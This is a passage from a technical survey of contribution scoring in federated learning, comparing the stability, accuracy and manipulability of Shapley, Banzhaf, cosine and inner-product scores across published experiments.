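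The interval formula assumes that rounds are independent. If they are correlated, the server can average the differences within long blocks of consecutive rounds and treat each block average as one observation. It should not treat smoothed scores as independent, because with a moving average that keeps 95 per cent of its old value, as in Xu and colleagues' method, the interval would be about six times too narrow.

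None of these intervals covers an error that persists throughout the run. To include the error from the choice of validation examples, the server can resample those examples with replacement and recalculate the scores on each resampled set. Repeating the whole run with different random choices takes more computation, but it also shows how much the scores depend on the path of training.

### Data Banzhaf

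The best-known experiment on repeated rankings scored individual photographs instead of participants. Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, used 2,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, a tenth of them with wrong labels. They drew 50,000 subsets for each of two measures, the Shapley value and the Banzhaf value, which gives every coalition the same weight. They trained a small neural network five times on every subset with different random seeds, and used its accuracy on held-out photographs as the subset's utility. This gave five rankings for each measure, and they produced five leave-one-out rankings with a similar amount of training. The average Spearman correlations between the five runs were:

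| Score | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.001 |
| Shapley value | 0.038 |
| Banzhaf value | 0.856 |

With leave-one-out or the Shapley value, fewer than 10 per cent of the photographs in the top half of the ranking stayed there in all five runs. Random rankings would have kept about 6 per cent there.

Part of the contrast comes from how Wang and Jia estimated the scores. For the Shapley value, they sampled joining orders. One order of 2,000 photographs passes through 2,000 subsets, so 50,000 subsets cover only 25 orders. Each photograph's score is therefore an average of 25 noisy differences. Their Banzhaf estimate is the average accuracy of the sampled subsets that contain a photograph minus the average accuracy of those that don't. Every subset helps to score every photograph, and each average covers about 25,000 subsets. If all accuracies have equally large, independent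 noise, the noise in the Banzhaf estimate is about 32 times smaller than in the Shapley estimate. Wang and Jia acknowledge that the results depend on the estimators.

The five runs also used the same subsets, so an unlucky choice of subsets would cause the same error in every run. This tends to make the rankings more alike, so the correlation of 0.856 doesn't show how well they would agree if each run drew new subsets.

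### The safety margin

The theory behind the Banzhaf value's stability doesn't depend on sampling. Wang and Jia consider two players, $i$ and $j$, where $i$ adds on average at least $\tau$ more than $j$ to coalitions of every size. They ask how much someone would have to change the utilities to reverse the order of the two scores. They measure a change by its length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all $2^n$ utilities. The safety margin is the length of the smallest change that can reverse such a pair. It is $\tau$ for leave-one-out, and

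$$\tau\, \frac{n-1}{\sqrt{\sum_{k=0}^{n-2} \binom{n-2}{k}^{-1}}} \quad \text{for the Shapley value,} \qquad \tau\, 2^{\,n/2-1} \quad \text{for the Banzhaf value.}$$

The Banzhaf value has the largest margin of all semivalues, which are the scores that satisfy the Shapley axioms other than efficiency. This is because a change does the most damage when it targets the coalitions with the most weight. With ten players, the Shapley value gives a weight of one tenth to what a player adds to the empty coalition, so an error in that one contribution has a large effect on the score. The Banzhaf value gives a weight of 1/512 to each of the 512 coalitions that a player can join, so an error in one does no more damage than the same error in another.

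The margin guards against the worst possible change, but it also determines the effect of ordinary noise. If every coalition's utility has independent normal noise with standard deviation $s$, and $i$'s advantage is exactly $\tau$ at every size, the chance of a wrong order is $\Phi(-m/(\sqrt{2}\,s))$, where $m$ is the margin. The last column of the table shows this chance for ten players when $s$ is five times $\tau$:

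| Score | Margin with 10 players | Margin with 20 players | Chance of a wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | $\tau$ | $\tau$ | 44% |
| Shapley value | $5.8\,\tau$ | $13\,\tau$ | 20% |
| Banzhaf value | $16\,\tau$ | $512\,\tau$ | 1.2% |

This advantage depends on noise that varies between coalitions, as it does when each coalition trains its own model. In an additive inner-product utility, the noise in participant $i$'s gradient changes the utility of every coalition that contains $i$ by the same amount, so averaging over coalitions can't cancel it. The Shapley, Banzhaf and leave-one-out scores are identical in this case, so switching to the Banzhaf value gives no protection against the noise.

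When the weights are rescaled and the datasets are the same size, the three scores differ but rank participants the same way, because replacing $j$ with $i$ in a coalition changes its utility by $(a_i - a_j)$ divided by the number of members. Reconstruction from measured losses has much the same problem when the steps are short, because all the recombined models are built from the same noisy updates.

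### Later tests of the Banzhaf value

*Robust Data Valuation with Weighted Banzhaf Values* (Li and Yu, 2023) repeated the comparison on 20 data sets with ten random seeds each. It scored 1,000 data points per set, or 2,000 for the two largest, and used 400,000 trained subsets for each estimate. Spearman correlations between runs ranged from 0.002 to 0.325 for the Shapley value and from 0.562 to 0.966 for the Banzhaf value, so the contrast also appears outside the original experiment.

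However, the Banzhaf value was the most consistent score on only one of the 20 data sets. Li and Yu also tested weighted Banzhaf values, in which each of the other data points joins the coalition with probability $w$. The ordinary Banzhaf value has $w = 0.5$, and leave-one-out has $w = 1$. On the other 19 sets, another $w$ gave more consistent rankings. Li and Yu explain this with a simple model in which each additional member multiplies the variance of the noise by a constant. The most robust score gives more weight to coalition sizes with less noisy utilities. The ordinary Banzhaf value is the most robust when the variance doesn't depend on coalition size. Wang and Jia's guarantee still holds, because it concerns the worst case and makes no assumption about the noise.

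A consistent ranking isn't necessarily useful. Sorting participants alphabetically, for example, gives the same order every time. Li and Yu gave a fifth of the data points wrong labels and checked how well each score identified them. The most consistent score was not the best at identifying wrong labels on any of the 20 data sets. The Banzhaf value did better than the Shapley value on 18 of them. In Wang and Jia's own tests on 13 data sets, it did better on eight and worse on four, with one tie.

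*On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (Tamine, Vono and colleagues, 2025) tested another kind of robustness by changing the performance measure from accuracy to the F1-score, which accounts for both false alarms and missed cases. Banzhaf rankings changed less than Shapley rankings on seven of eight data sets. On one of these, a credit data set, the Kendall correlation between the accuracy and F1 rankings was −0.47 for Shapley and 0.87 for Banzhaf. On the eighth, it was 0.67 for Shapley and 0.40 for Banzhaf.

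*Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (2026) reports that adding useless data points to a data set reduced the total Shapley value of the original points by more than 25 per cent but didn't change their Banzhaf values. This stability protects honest contributors from people who add junk to a data market, but it is unrelated to randomness in training.

All these studies scored individual data points. A single photograph among 2,000 barely affects a model's accuracy, so random variation in training easily hides its contribution. A hospital with thousands of records usually has a much larger effect. The correlation of 0.038 shows how badly Shapley rankings can fail, but it can't be used to estimate how repeatable rankings of participants are.

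### Errors from sampling coalitions

Methods that measure the performance of coalitions have another source of random error if they sample joining orders. Even with noiseless utilities, a participant's estimated score depends on which orders the server draws. In the project worth 100 points, A's contributions in the six orders average 35 points with a standard deviation of 27, so an estimate from ten random orders has a standard error of 8.5 points.

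Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Variance reduced Shapley value estimation for trustworthy data valuation*, show how large this error can be for machine-learning data. They used 1,000 random orders to estimate the Shapley values of clothing images, and repeated the calculation 50 times. The estimates varied a great deal relative to the values themselves, even though the classifier they used, naive Bayes, involves no random choices in training.

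Much of the variation arises because a data point usually adds more to a small coalition than to a large one, and random orders place it early or late by chance. Wu and colleagues therefore sample coalitions of each size separately, which is called stratified sampling. They take more samples for the sizes at which marginal contributions vary most. The true variation is unknown, so they approximate it. They prove that the best allocation of samples across sizes never gives a larger variance than sampling whole orders.

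In the three-person project, A always adds 50 points when it joins first and 10 when it joins last. Only its contribution in second place varies, and it is either 10 or 80 depending on who joined first. Stratified sampling can therefore use one of the ten samples for first place, one for last place and eight for second place, which reduces the standard error from 8.5 points to 4.1.

An additive utility has no error from sampling orders, because a single order gives the exact score. This is an advantage of first-order scores for ranking. A server that does sample orders should draw new ones in every round so that the errors average out. If it reuses the same few orders, the errors can persist.

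### Noise for privacy

Participants sometimes add noise on purpose, because a gradient can reveal information about the records behind it. Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect what others see. Adding or removing one record can raise the probability of any set of outcomes by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, plus a small constant. To achieve this, a participant shortens any gradient that exceeds a maximum length and adds normally distributed noise to every entry.

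Zhou and colleagues studied how this affects scores based on sampled joining orders. In their setting, the participants update a model one after another in each order, so $k$ orders require $k$ noisy gradients from each participant. Each additional gradient reveals more about the same records, so the variance of the noise in each gradient has to grow in proportion to $k$ to keep the overall privacy guarantee fixed.

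More orders then make the scores worse. Because the loss is curved, part of its response depends on the squared noise, and with $k$ orders the variance of this part grows with $k^2$. Averaging over the orders divides that variance by only $k$, so it still grows in proportion to $k$. Zhou and colleagues prove this for linear and logistic regression, and for neural networks under additional assumptions about the shape of the loss.

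The solution is to reuse noisy gradients that a participant has already released, which causes no additional privacy loss. In the simplest version, the participant's update in the $t$-th order is the average of its first $t$ noisy gradients. The noise in successive updates is then correlated, and its variance falls as $t$ grows. The variance of the score then grows no faster than $(\log k)^2$. This variance stays below a fixed limit if the server also discards the marginal contributions from an initial fraction of the orders, when the averages still contain few gradients. The proof assumes that a participant's gradients in different orders are independent draws from one distribution, although they come from different models.

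Zhou and colleagues tested how well the scores separated correctly labelled from mislabelled digit images. They measured this by the probability that a random correct image scores higher than a random mislabelled one, so guessing gives 0.5. The results for the Banzhaf value were:

| Noise | Probability |
|---|---|
| None | 0.985 |
| Independent | 0.532 |
| Correlated | 0.616 |
| Correlated, first half of the orders discarded | 0.808 |
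| Correlated, first nine tenths discarded | 0.827 |

The Banzhaf value alone thus gave almost no protection against privacy noise. In a federated test with 50 participants on CIFAR-10, independent noise lowered this probability by 0.167 and correlated noise lowered it by 0.042. Zhou and colleagues discarded only the first fifth of the evaluations in that test, because early rounds contain the largest contributions.

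First-order scores depend linearly on the noise and need only one gradient from each participant per round. But a fixed privacy guarantee for the whole run requires the noise variance in each round to grow in proportion to the number of rounds $T$. If privacy noise is the main source of error, $\sigma$ is then proportional to $\sqrt{T}$, which cancels the $\sqrt{T}$ in the formula for the probability of a wrong order, so running more rounds does not improve the ranking.

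Adding noise to the finished scores instead of the gradients is difficult too. *Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation* (2026) notes that each data point belongs to half of all coalitions, so one person's record can affect a large share of the utilities behind everyone else's Shapley value. The paper measured the largest change in scores that a single data point caused. Even under optimistic conditions, the noise needed to hide that point would probably have overwhelmed the differences between the scores.

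## How the scores compare with independent measures of contribution

A ranking that repeats perfectly can still be wrong, so researchers compare it with another measure of contribution. They mostly use dataset size, deliberately added label errors, the effect of retraining without a participant, or Shapley values from retraining on every coalition. Most of these comparisons test Shapley values computed from measured performance, and some test cosine similarity with the group's update. Very few test the inner product with a validation gradient, so the evidence about that score is mostly indirect.

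### What each standard leaves out

Dataset size takes no computation, and researchers know it exactly in an experiment, but it doesn't measure how useful the data is. Suppose again that three hospitals hold 100, 300 and 600 records and have inner products of 5, 0 and 4. First-order scores give the hospital with 300 records no credit, which is correct because its update doesn't lower the validation loss. A comparison with dataset size would count this as an error of 30 percentage points, because the hospital holds 30% of the records.

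Many scores also include dataset size. A first-order score with fixed weights is $\eta\, w_i\, a_i$, where $w_i$ is the participant's share of the data. If all participants hold similar records, their inner products $a_i$ are equal and their scores are proportional to dataset size. Close agreement with dataset size then shows only that the formula contains the averaging weight.

Planted label errors provide a known order of quality. They don't determine how much less a participant with 25 per cent wrong labels should earn than one with none, so they can test a ranking but not a division of payment. They also test only whether a score detects wrong labels. Garima and colleagues, for example, found most of the wrong labels among their photographs using gradient lengths alone. A score can therefore pass this test and still fail to rank participants whose labels are all correct.

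Retraining without a participant measures the actual effect of removing them, so it is the right measure for a group deciding whether to exclude someone. But *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* points out that the resulting leave-one-out scores overlook interactions between participants' data. Training results also vary randomly, so measuring a small effect takes many repetitions.

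Shapley values from retraining take those interactions into account, but they are practical to compute only for small groups, and a method that works for nine participants may not work for a thousand. Shapley values described as "exact" can also mislead. *Rewarding the Heroes* enumerated all 65,536 coalitions of 16 participants, but it measured utility as the fall in validation loss after a single step. HGS-Shapley's close agreement with these values shows that the method averages well over coalitions, but not that one-step gains match what each coalition would have achieved by training on its own.

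### Retraining on every coalition

Jaramillo Velez and colleagues tested whether reconstruction can stand in for retraining. They used three collections of medical images and the CIFAR-10 photographs, and divided each unevenly among nine participants, few enough to train a separate model for every coalition. The table gives the Spearman correlations between several scores and the Shapley values from retraining:

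| Images | Reconstructed Shapley value | Leave-one-out | Average of joining first and last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | 0.990 | 0.741 | 0.861 |
| Brain scans | 0.982 | 0.517 | 0.975 |
| Tissue | 0.966 | 0.749 | 0.837 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.996 | 0.483 | 0.831 |

Reconstructed Shapley values ranked the participants almost exactly as retraining did, which supports using them as a standard in similar experiments. However, the participants were scored after only ten rounds, when the models from different coalitions had had little time to diverge.

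The last column averages what a participant adds to the empty coalition and what it adds to everyone else. It needs only two contributions per participant, yet it did much better than leave-one-out. This is because, in the second-order formula with fixed weights, a participant's contribution when it joins last includes its full interaction with everyone else, and its contribution when it joins first includes none. The average therefore includes half of that interaction, as the Shapley value does. Only interactions among three or more participants cause an error.

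Jaramillo Velez and colleagues also compared a cosine score with the reconstructed Shapley values. The average rank correlations were between 0.00 and 0.21, with a standard deviation between runs of 0.67 on the skin images. The printed formula takes the cosine between two whole models, one with only participant $i$'s update and one with everybody's, rather than between updates, so the low correlations aren't strong evidence against scores based on group alignment.

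These two models differ by the sum of the other participants' updates. If the parameter vector has length 100 and that sum has length 1, the cosine between the models is about 0.99995 or higher. The tiny differences between participants' scores then depend on how short the others' combined update is, which makes the score approximately a leave-one-out score for the squared length of the group's update. If the software follows the printed formula, the low correlations are weak evidence about the usual cosine between a participant's update and the group's.

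### Dataset size as the standard

Geimer and colleagues compared reconstructed Shapley values with dataset size in more than 20,000 training runs on four image collections. Three participants shared the data in two collections, and five shared it in the other two. The participants held different amounts of data but similar mixtures of classes, so dataset size is a more reasonable standard than usual. The server combined the updates with one of eight aggregation rules, including ordinary weighted averaging, versions with momentum or Adam, the median of the updates, and Krum, which guards against hostile participants by excluding updates far from the others.

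Geimer and colleagues expressed each participant's score as a share of the total and measured the squared distance from the dataset shares. They compared this with equal pay, which gives everyone $1/n$. They drew the dataset shares from a Dirichlet distribution, a common model for random shares, with a parameter $c$ that makes the shares more even as it grows. The expected squared distance for equal pay is then

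$$\frac{n-1}{n^2 c + n} .$$

The table shows their results for two local passes over the data per round:

| Images and participants | Dataset sizes | Ordinary averaging | Krum | Equal pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, three | Very uneven ($c = 1$) | 0.0371 | 0.2271 | 0.1667 |
| CIFAR-10, three | Slightly uneven ($c = 10$) | 0.0086 | 0.0714 | 0.0215 |
| CIFAR-10, three | Nearly equal ($c = 100$) | 0.0077 | 0.0230 | 0.0022 |
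| MNIST, five | Very uneven ($c = 1$) | 0.0342 | 0.0593 | 0.1333 |
| MNIST, five | Slightly uneven ($c = 10$) | 0.0130 | 0.0185 | 0.0157 |
| MNIST, five | Nearly equal ($c = 100$) | 0.0118 | 0.0123 | 0.0016 |

Shapley values were much closer to the standard than equal pay when sizes were very uneven, except with Krum on some collections. When sizes were nearly equal, equal pay was closer on every collection under all eight rules.

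The comparison even favours the Shapley values, because Geimer and colleagues tuned them to match the dataset shares. They give later rounds less weight and ignore any after a cut-off. For each rule, they used the average of the cut-offs that had brought the scores closest to those shares.

Squared distances also make the errors look small. With three participants, a squared distance of 0.037 can mean that one share is 16 percentage points too high and the other two are 8 points too low. Under ordinary averaging, the largest error in any participant's share averaged 5 to 14 points when sizes were very uneven. With nearly equal sizes it was 6 to 10 points, which is serious when each of five participants is due about 20 per cent.

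The differences between rules were larger still. In some runs with three participants, changing the rule moved a participant's share by up to 50 per cent of the total reward. Even switching from ordinary averaging to another rule moved it by up to 30 per cent. No rule was consistently closest to the dataset shares, so participants who knew the likely results could each argue for the rule that gave them the largest share.

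Geimer and colleagues argue that contributions shouldn't change when the data, model and training objective stay the same. This is reasonable if the group wants to value data. Reconstruction, however, assigns credit for the updates in one recorded run, and different aggregation rules produce different runs. An unusual update may have a large effect on an average and almost none on a median, so its score can correctly differ between the two. The large differences show that the scores are unreliable measures of the data, but not necessarily that they divide the credit for each run incorrectly.

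### Averaging over aggregation rules

*FedRandom*, by the same three researchers, treats the scores from different rules as noisy estimates of one true contribution. Its method picks one of five rules at random in each round, repeats the whole training 30 times and averages the resulting shares. The paper compared this with averaging the shares from eight separate runs, each using a different rule throughout. It tested both methods in 324 scenarios, with the same image collections and ways of dividing the data as before.

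The random method gave a smaller spread between runs in 94 per cent of scenarios. Its average shares were closer to the dataset shares in 85 per cent, and its largest error for any participant was smaller in 82 per cent. Like the earlier study, the paper used reconstructed Shapley values, so neither study tested inner products.

The smaller spread follows largely from the design. Suppose the choice of rule shifts a participant's share with a standard deviation of 5 points. If a run picks a new rule in each of 25 equally weighted rounds, the standard deviation of the average shift is only 1 point. Each run already averages over rules, so the runs resemble one another even if all the rules share a bias.

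Another possible cause of the improvement in accuracy is that the comparison average includes Krum, which had often done badly in the earlier study, while the random method leaves it out. A fairer test would have averaged separate runs of the five rules that the random method uses. The improvement was also smaller than the abstract suggests. According to the abstract, the distance from the standard fell by more than a third in half of all scenarios, but the average distance fell by that much in only three of the 36 reported settings.

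On CIFAR-100 with slightly uneven dataset sizes, the largest error in a participant's share averaged about 27 percentage points, while the standard deviation between runs was about 0.3 points. The scores were therefore badly wrong by the paper's own standard, even though they barely changed between runs.

*FedRandom* doesn't compare its method with equal pay, but the formula from the earlier study allows the comparison. For nearly equal datasets, the average unsquared distance between equal pay and the dataset shares is at most 0.05. The average distance for the random method was between 0.11 and 0.35, so equal pay would again have been much closer to the dataset shares.

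### Does the cosine measure quality or size?

Pejo, Biczok and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, compared a cosine score with GTG-Shapley, which uses measured loss. They trained models on CIFAR-10 with five participants and repeated each experiment ten times. The cosine score comes from FedAdp, which, as *FedImp* (2026) explains, weights participants by the angle between their gradients and the group's. In one experiment, the participants had different amounts of data and different mixtures of classes. The server used ordinary averaging:

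| Participant | Share of the data | Cosine score | GTG-Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.5% | 0.170 | 0.201 |
| 2 | 51.1% | 0.556 | 0.187 |
| 3 | 14.0% | 0.128 | 0.195 |
| 4 | 6.1% | 0.054 | 0.198 |
| 5 | 10.3% | 0.091 | 0.219 |

The cosine score matches dataset size almost perfectly, while GTG-Shapley does slightly worse than giving every participant the same score. But the self-term alone could produce the cosine score's close match. If all five updates had the same length and were perpendicular to one another, only the self-term would be nonzero, and each participant's cosine with the combined update would be proportional to its averaging weight. Dividing the cosines by their sum would then give exactly each participant's share of the data, regardless of the data's quality.

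The printed formula suggests an even more direct influence of size. It averages one minus the cosine over the rounds to get a number $d_i$ between 0 and 2, and sets the score to

$$\frac{1 - e^{-1/d_i}}{1 + e^{-1/d_i}} .$$

This function's values lie between 0.245 and 1, so one participant's score can be at most about four times another's. In the table, participant 2's score is ten times participant 4's, so the published formula can't be the whole calculation. Most likely, the software also multiplies the scores by dataset size.

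An experiment with label noise is a better test of quality. The participants had similar data, apparently in equal amounts, but the researchers randomly reassigned an increasing share of the labels:

| Labels reassigned at random | Cosine score, ordinary averaging | GTG-Shapley, ordinary averaging | Cosine score, Krum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.215 | 0.203 | 0.188 |
| 25% | 0.213 | 0.193 | 0.190 |
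| 50% | 0.206 | 0.197 | 0.192 |
| 75% | 0.193 | 0.218 | 0.219 |
| 100% | 0.173 | 0.189 | 0.212 |

With ordinary averaging, the cosine score fell steadily as the noise increased. If the datasets were equally large, size can't explain this, so the score reflected data quality. But the participant with completely random labels scored only a fifth less than the one with clean labels. If scores also rise in proportion to dataset size, that participant could make up the difference with about 25 per cent more data.

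The order no longer held under Krum, and the two participants with the most noise received the highest scores. This version of Krum takes the single update closest to its nearest neighbours as the new combined update. Pejo and colleagues suspect that it performed poorly because nearly every participant had some wrong labels. Another possible reason is that Krum measures ordinary distance, which favours short updates because they lie close together even if they point in different directions. The chosen participant's update then has a cosine of 1 with the reference, because the two are the same update.

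GTG-Shapley gave all five participants similar scores that didn't follow the noise. The standard deviations over the ten repeats were between 0.025 and 0.057, so the differences between its average scores may be due to chance. Some scores were negative, so Pejo and colleagues applied an offset before turning them into shares, which may partly explain the similarity. Adding a large constant to every score makes the shares more alike. For example, scores of 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 give shares from 40 per cent down to zero, but after adding 20 to each, the shares range only from 22 to 18 per cent. They don't report the size of the offset they used.

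Jaramillo Velez and colleagues, who include two of the researchers behind the previous result, gave nine participants evenly spaced amounts of label noise and used several scores as averaging weights. Reconstructed Shapley values produced better models than cosine or leave-one-out scores did, so the previous result doesn't show that measured-loss Shapley values generally fail to detect wrong labels.

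Pejo and colleagues also tested a participant that flipped its labels or reversed its gradient. The cosine score always ranked this participant last. GTG-Shapley did not always do so, and it gave the participant with flipped labels the highest score under Zeno, a rule that drops updates that do badly on trusted data. If the rule has removed an update, adding it to a coalition changes little, so the participant that sent it doesn't get the low score it should.

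The paper's conclusion that cosine scores depend strongly on the aggregation rule holds for Krum in the noise experiment, but not for the rules compared in the experiment with uneven datasets. There, the cosine scores under ordinary averaging and two rules designed for uneven data differed by at most 0.001. Some of these differences were statistically significant because the scores hardly varied between repeats, but they are too small to matter for payment.

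### Changing the validation data

A score based on validation data can also change without any change in the participants or their updates. For inner products, the effect is easy to calculate. Let $q$ be the share of adults among the validation patients, and let $a_i^{\text{child}}$ and $a_i^{\text{adult}}$ be participant $i$'s inner products with the gradients for each age group. Then

$$a_i = (1-q)\, a_i^{\text{child}} + q\, a_i^{\text{adult}} .$$

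Suppose that a children's hospital has inner products of 4 for children and −1 for adults, while a general hospital has 1 and 3. The children's hospital ranks higher if fewer than 43 per cent of the validation patients are adults, and the general hospital ranks higher otherwise. Each ranking is correct for its own mixture of patients. Without any additional training, a server can calculate the inner products for each group separately and tell participants at what mixture the ranking would change.

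*Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts* made a less obvious change by adding random noise to the features of its validation examples. The noise reduced the number of positive Shapley values and moved the values towards zero. The paper used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new case the most common label among the five most similar training examples. Altering a validation example's features changes its neighbours, and therefore which training examples receive credit. Values shrank most for validation examples near the boundary between two classes, but most of the loss of positive values came from examples away from the boundary.

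A server that excludes everyone with a negative score might therefore exclude more participants merely because its validation data are noisy. The effect on rankings is less clear, because the paper reports averages, spreads and numbers of positive values but not rank correlations. If every value shrank by half, for example, the order and the shares would stay the same.

The proposed correction doesn't answer this question either. It rescales the noisy values to match the spread of those from clean validation data, then shifts them to restore the original number of positive values. This requires clean results, which a server with noisy data doesn't have. The paper evaluates the correction by the spread and the number of positive values, the same two quantities the correction adjusts to match.

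Inner products may respond differently to feature noise than nearest-neighbour scores do. A small change in the features can suddenly replace a nearest neighbour, whereas the validation gradient of a smooth model changes gradually. Feature noise can still bias inner products, because random sampling leaves them unbiased only if the validation examples come from the right population, and records with added noise don't.

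The scores also depend on what the server measures on the validation data. *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* scored the same participants for their effects on four properties of a model: accuracy, equal treatment of two groups, tolerance of random noise, and resistance to inputs designed to fool it. The rank correlations between the accuracy scores and the other three sets of scores ranged from −0.08 to 0.08 with 20 participants, and from −0.39 to 0.31 with four. All the scores came from GTG-Shapley with reconstructed models.

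The paper concludes that the four kinds of contribution are largely independent. Noise in the scores could also explain the low correlations, especially when participants have similar data and there is little real difference to measure. Comparing the accuracy rankings from separate runs would have helped. If those rankings agreed no better with one another than with the fairness rankings, we could learn nothing about fairness from the low correlations. The noise tolerance and attack resistance scores did correlate above 0.5 with each other in the tests with four participants and uneven data, but they came from the same recombined models, so they may share errors as well as a real signal.

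### When high scores don't make a good group

Even correct Shapley values can be a poor guide to choosing participants. In the three-person project worth 100 points, A and B score 35 each and C scores 30. A server that can keep only two people and chooses them by score would keep A and B, who achieve 60 points together, although either of them would achieve 90 with C. The Shapley value averages B's contributions over all coalitions, including those without A, but once the server has chosen A, B adds only 10 points.

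*Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (Tian, Fan and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem for single training examples. Ten players have 1,023 non-empty coalitions, each with its own utility, but only ten Shapley values. Very different games can therefore have identical scores, and no rule that uses only those scores can choose the best group in all of them. Selection by score works only if the sum of a group's scores indicates how well the group performs together, and Tian and colleagues show that it often doesn't when utility is validation accuracy.

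One explanation is that training examples help with different parts of a task. Two examples may have the same score even though one helps the model recognise cats and the other helps it recognise dogs. If the selected set already contains many cats, adding another cat helps much less than adding a dog, but the two scores are still equal.

Their method, called NASH, calculates a separate Shapley value $\phi_i(v)$ for each training example $i$ and validation example $v$. It then builds a set $M$ of a given size, at each step adding the example that most increases

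$$\sum_v \left[ 1 - \exp\Big( -\lambda \sum_{i \in M} \phi_i(v) \Big) \right],$$

where $\lambda$ is a positive constant. Each term levels off as the credit for that validation example accumulates, so more help with an example that the model already gets right adds little.

Suppose A and B each have scores of 3 and 0 on two validation examples, while C has scores of 0 and 2. A and B have the highest totals. With $\lambda = 1$, the objective is 1.00 for A and B and 1.81 for A and C, so NASH selects A and C. Calculating the separate scores takes almost no extra time because measuring accuracy already requires a prediction for every validation example.

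Tian and colleagues tested the method with simple statistical models and with two language models, BERT and Llama-2-7B. On ordinary data without planted errors, selecting the examples with the highest Shapley values sometimes worked no better than selecting them at random. NASH did better at every selection size. Selection by Shapley value worked better as they added more wrong labels, because a wrong label does harm in almost any group of examples. Success with planted label errors is therefore weak evidence that a score can be used to choose the best of several honest participants.

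First-order scores with fixed weights avoid this problem for a single short step. Their utility is additive, so a group's scores sum exactly to its predicted loss reduction, and the highest-scoring participants form the best group of a given size. Over a longer run, once the model has learned from one participant's data, a second participant with the same data becomes less useful. Selecting both because each had a high inner product at the start can then repeat the mistake of choosing A and B.

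TracIn was the only inner-product score that Tian and colleagues tested, in their language-model experiments. NASH selected better data than a method that took the examples with the highest TracIn scores. But the two methods differed in how they scored and selected examples, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered. TracIn also gives a separate score for every validation example, so NASH's selection rule could use inner products instead of Shapley values, but Tian and colleagues didn't test this.

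## When payment depends on the score

In most of these experiments, participants trained as instructed regardless of how they were scored. If the score determines their pay, participants have a reason to send whichever update scores highest, even if training on their data would produce a different one.

### What each formula rewards

A first-order score with fixed weights, $\eta\, w_i\, g_i \cdot h$, rewards long updates. If a participant makes its update $c$ times as long, its score also becomes $c$ times as high, without limit. The actual effect on the loss does have a limit. In the earlier example with a curved loss, participant 3 lowers the loss by $0.5c - 0.125c^2$:

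| Length of update, $c$ | First-order score | Actual reduction in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 10 | 5 | −7.5 |

Scaling all updates to the same length removes this incentive and leaves only the direction to choose.

The direction with the highest score is that of $h$ itself, so a validation reference rewards fitting the validation data. A participant who knows those data needs no records of its own. Suppose it computes the gradient $\hat h$ on the server's $m$ validation examples and sends that. Leaving out $\eta$ and $w_i$, its expected score is

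$$\mathbb{E} \lVert \hat h \rVert^2 = \lVert h \rVert^2 + \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_h)}{m} ,$$

but the update improves the model on new cases only at the rate $\lVert h \rVert^2$. The last term pays the participant for fitting the noise in the validation sample. If $\lVert h \rVert^2$ is 1 and the noise energy is 0.5, a third of the score is for noise. Scoring with a separate sample that participants never see removes this term. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) describes a contest by Abernethy and Frongillo that reveals the test labels only at the end and then pays for each update according to how much it lowered the loss. Participants post collateral, so harmful updates cost them money.

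Paying participants by their cosine with the combined update rewards imitation. They all receive the shared model before and after each round, so they can work out the last combined update. In the earlier example with ten participants, the only one with rare data had a cosine of 0.11. If it sent the previous round's combined update instead, its cosine would be 0.995, and the group would lose its only source of that data.

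Rescaling the weights within each coalition, as GTG-Shapley does, rewards participants for splitting their data across several registrations. Suppose two hospitals have equally large datasets and identical gradients. Every coalition then has the same utility, so in any joining order the first to join gets all the credit, and each hospital scores half of the total. If one hospital divides its records between two registrations, there are three participants with an equal chance of being first, and that hospital receives two thirds. With ten registrations it receives ten elevenths, although the model is the same. With fixed weights, it would receive half however many times it registered.

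Payment also affects how much data honest participants supply. *Understanding Federated Learning Through the Lens of Mechanism Design* (Alkarmi, Chen and Liu, 2026) analyses a model in which data are costly and each additional record helps less than the one before. Total welfare is highest when participants add data until the benefit of one more record to everyone equals its cost. Shapley payments lead them to supply more than this, because the Shapley value also averages over small coalitions, where data are scarce and an additional record is worth more.

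For example, suppose two participants each gain $1 - 1/(1+s)$ from a total of $s$ units of data, at a cost of 0.02 per unit. Welfare is highest when each supplies 4.5 units, but with Shapley payments each supplies about 7. Total welfare falls only slightly, from 1.62 to 1.59. More seriously, when participants hold different kinds of data, Shapley payments can leave one of them worse off than training alone, even though its data help the others. Alkarmi and colleagues compare Shapley payments with a rule that maximises welfare and, under mild conditions, makes joining worthwhile for everyone, but no longer matches each participant's benefit to its Shapley value.

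### Imitating the group

*ACE* (Xu, Jia and colleagues, 2024) tested imitation against five scoring methods: Shapley values and leave-one-out scores based on validation loss, the validation accuracy of each participant's own model, and two cosine scores, including the cosine gradient Shapley value. Instead of training, the manipulating participant used the models it had already received to predict the next combined update, and sent that prediction. It knew which scoring method the server used but had no access to the validation data or to anyone else's update.

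The manipulator was the participant with the lowest honest score. In one test with ten participants, it rose from last place to second. Across tests with 10, 20 and 50 participants, it reached first place in 14 of 18 settings. But ranks may exaggerate the effect on pay. When the manipulator rose to second place, it received 10.8 per cent of the total score, compared with an equal share of 10 per cent.

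The formulas explain why imitation also works against validation scores. If a participant sends the combined update $g_N$, its inner product with the validation gradient is

$$g_N \cdot h = \sum_j w_j\, a_j ,$$

the weighted average of everyone's inner products. Imitation therefore helps participants who would score below average and hurts those who would score above it. It helps more if the server scales updates to the same length, because the combined update contains less noise. Suppose ten participants have the same true gradient, which points in the direction of $h$, and each has a noise energy ten times the gradient's squared length. An honest update then has a cosine of about 0.30 with $h$, and the combined update has one of 0.71. If the true gradient changes little from one round to the next, an imitator can score more than twice as high as the participants it copies.

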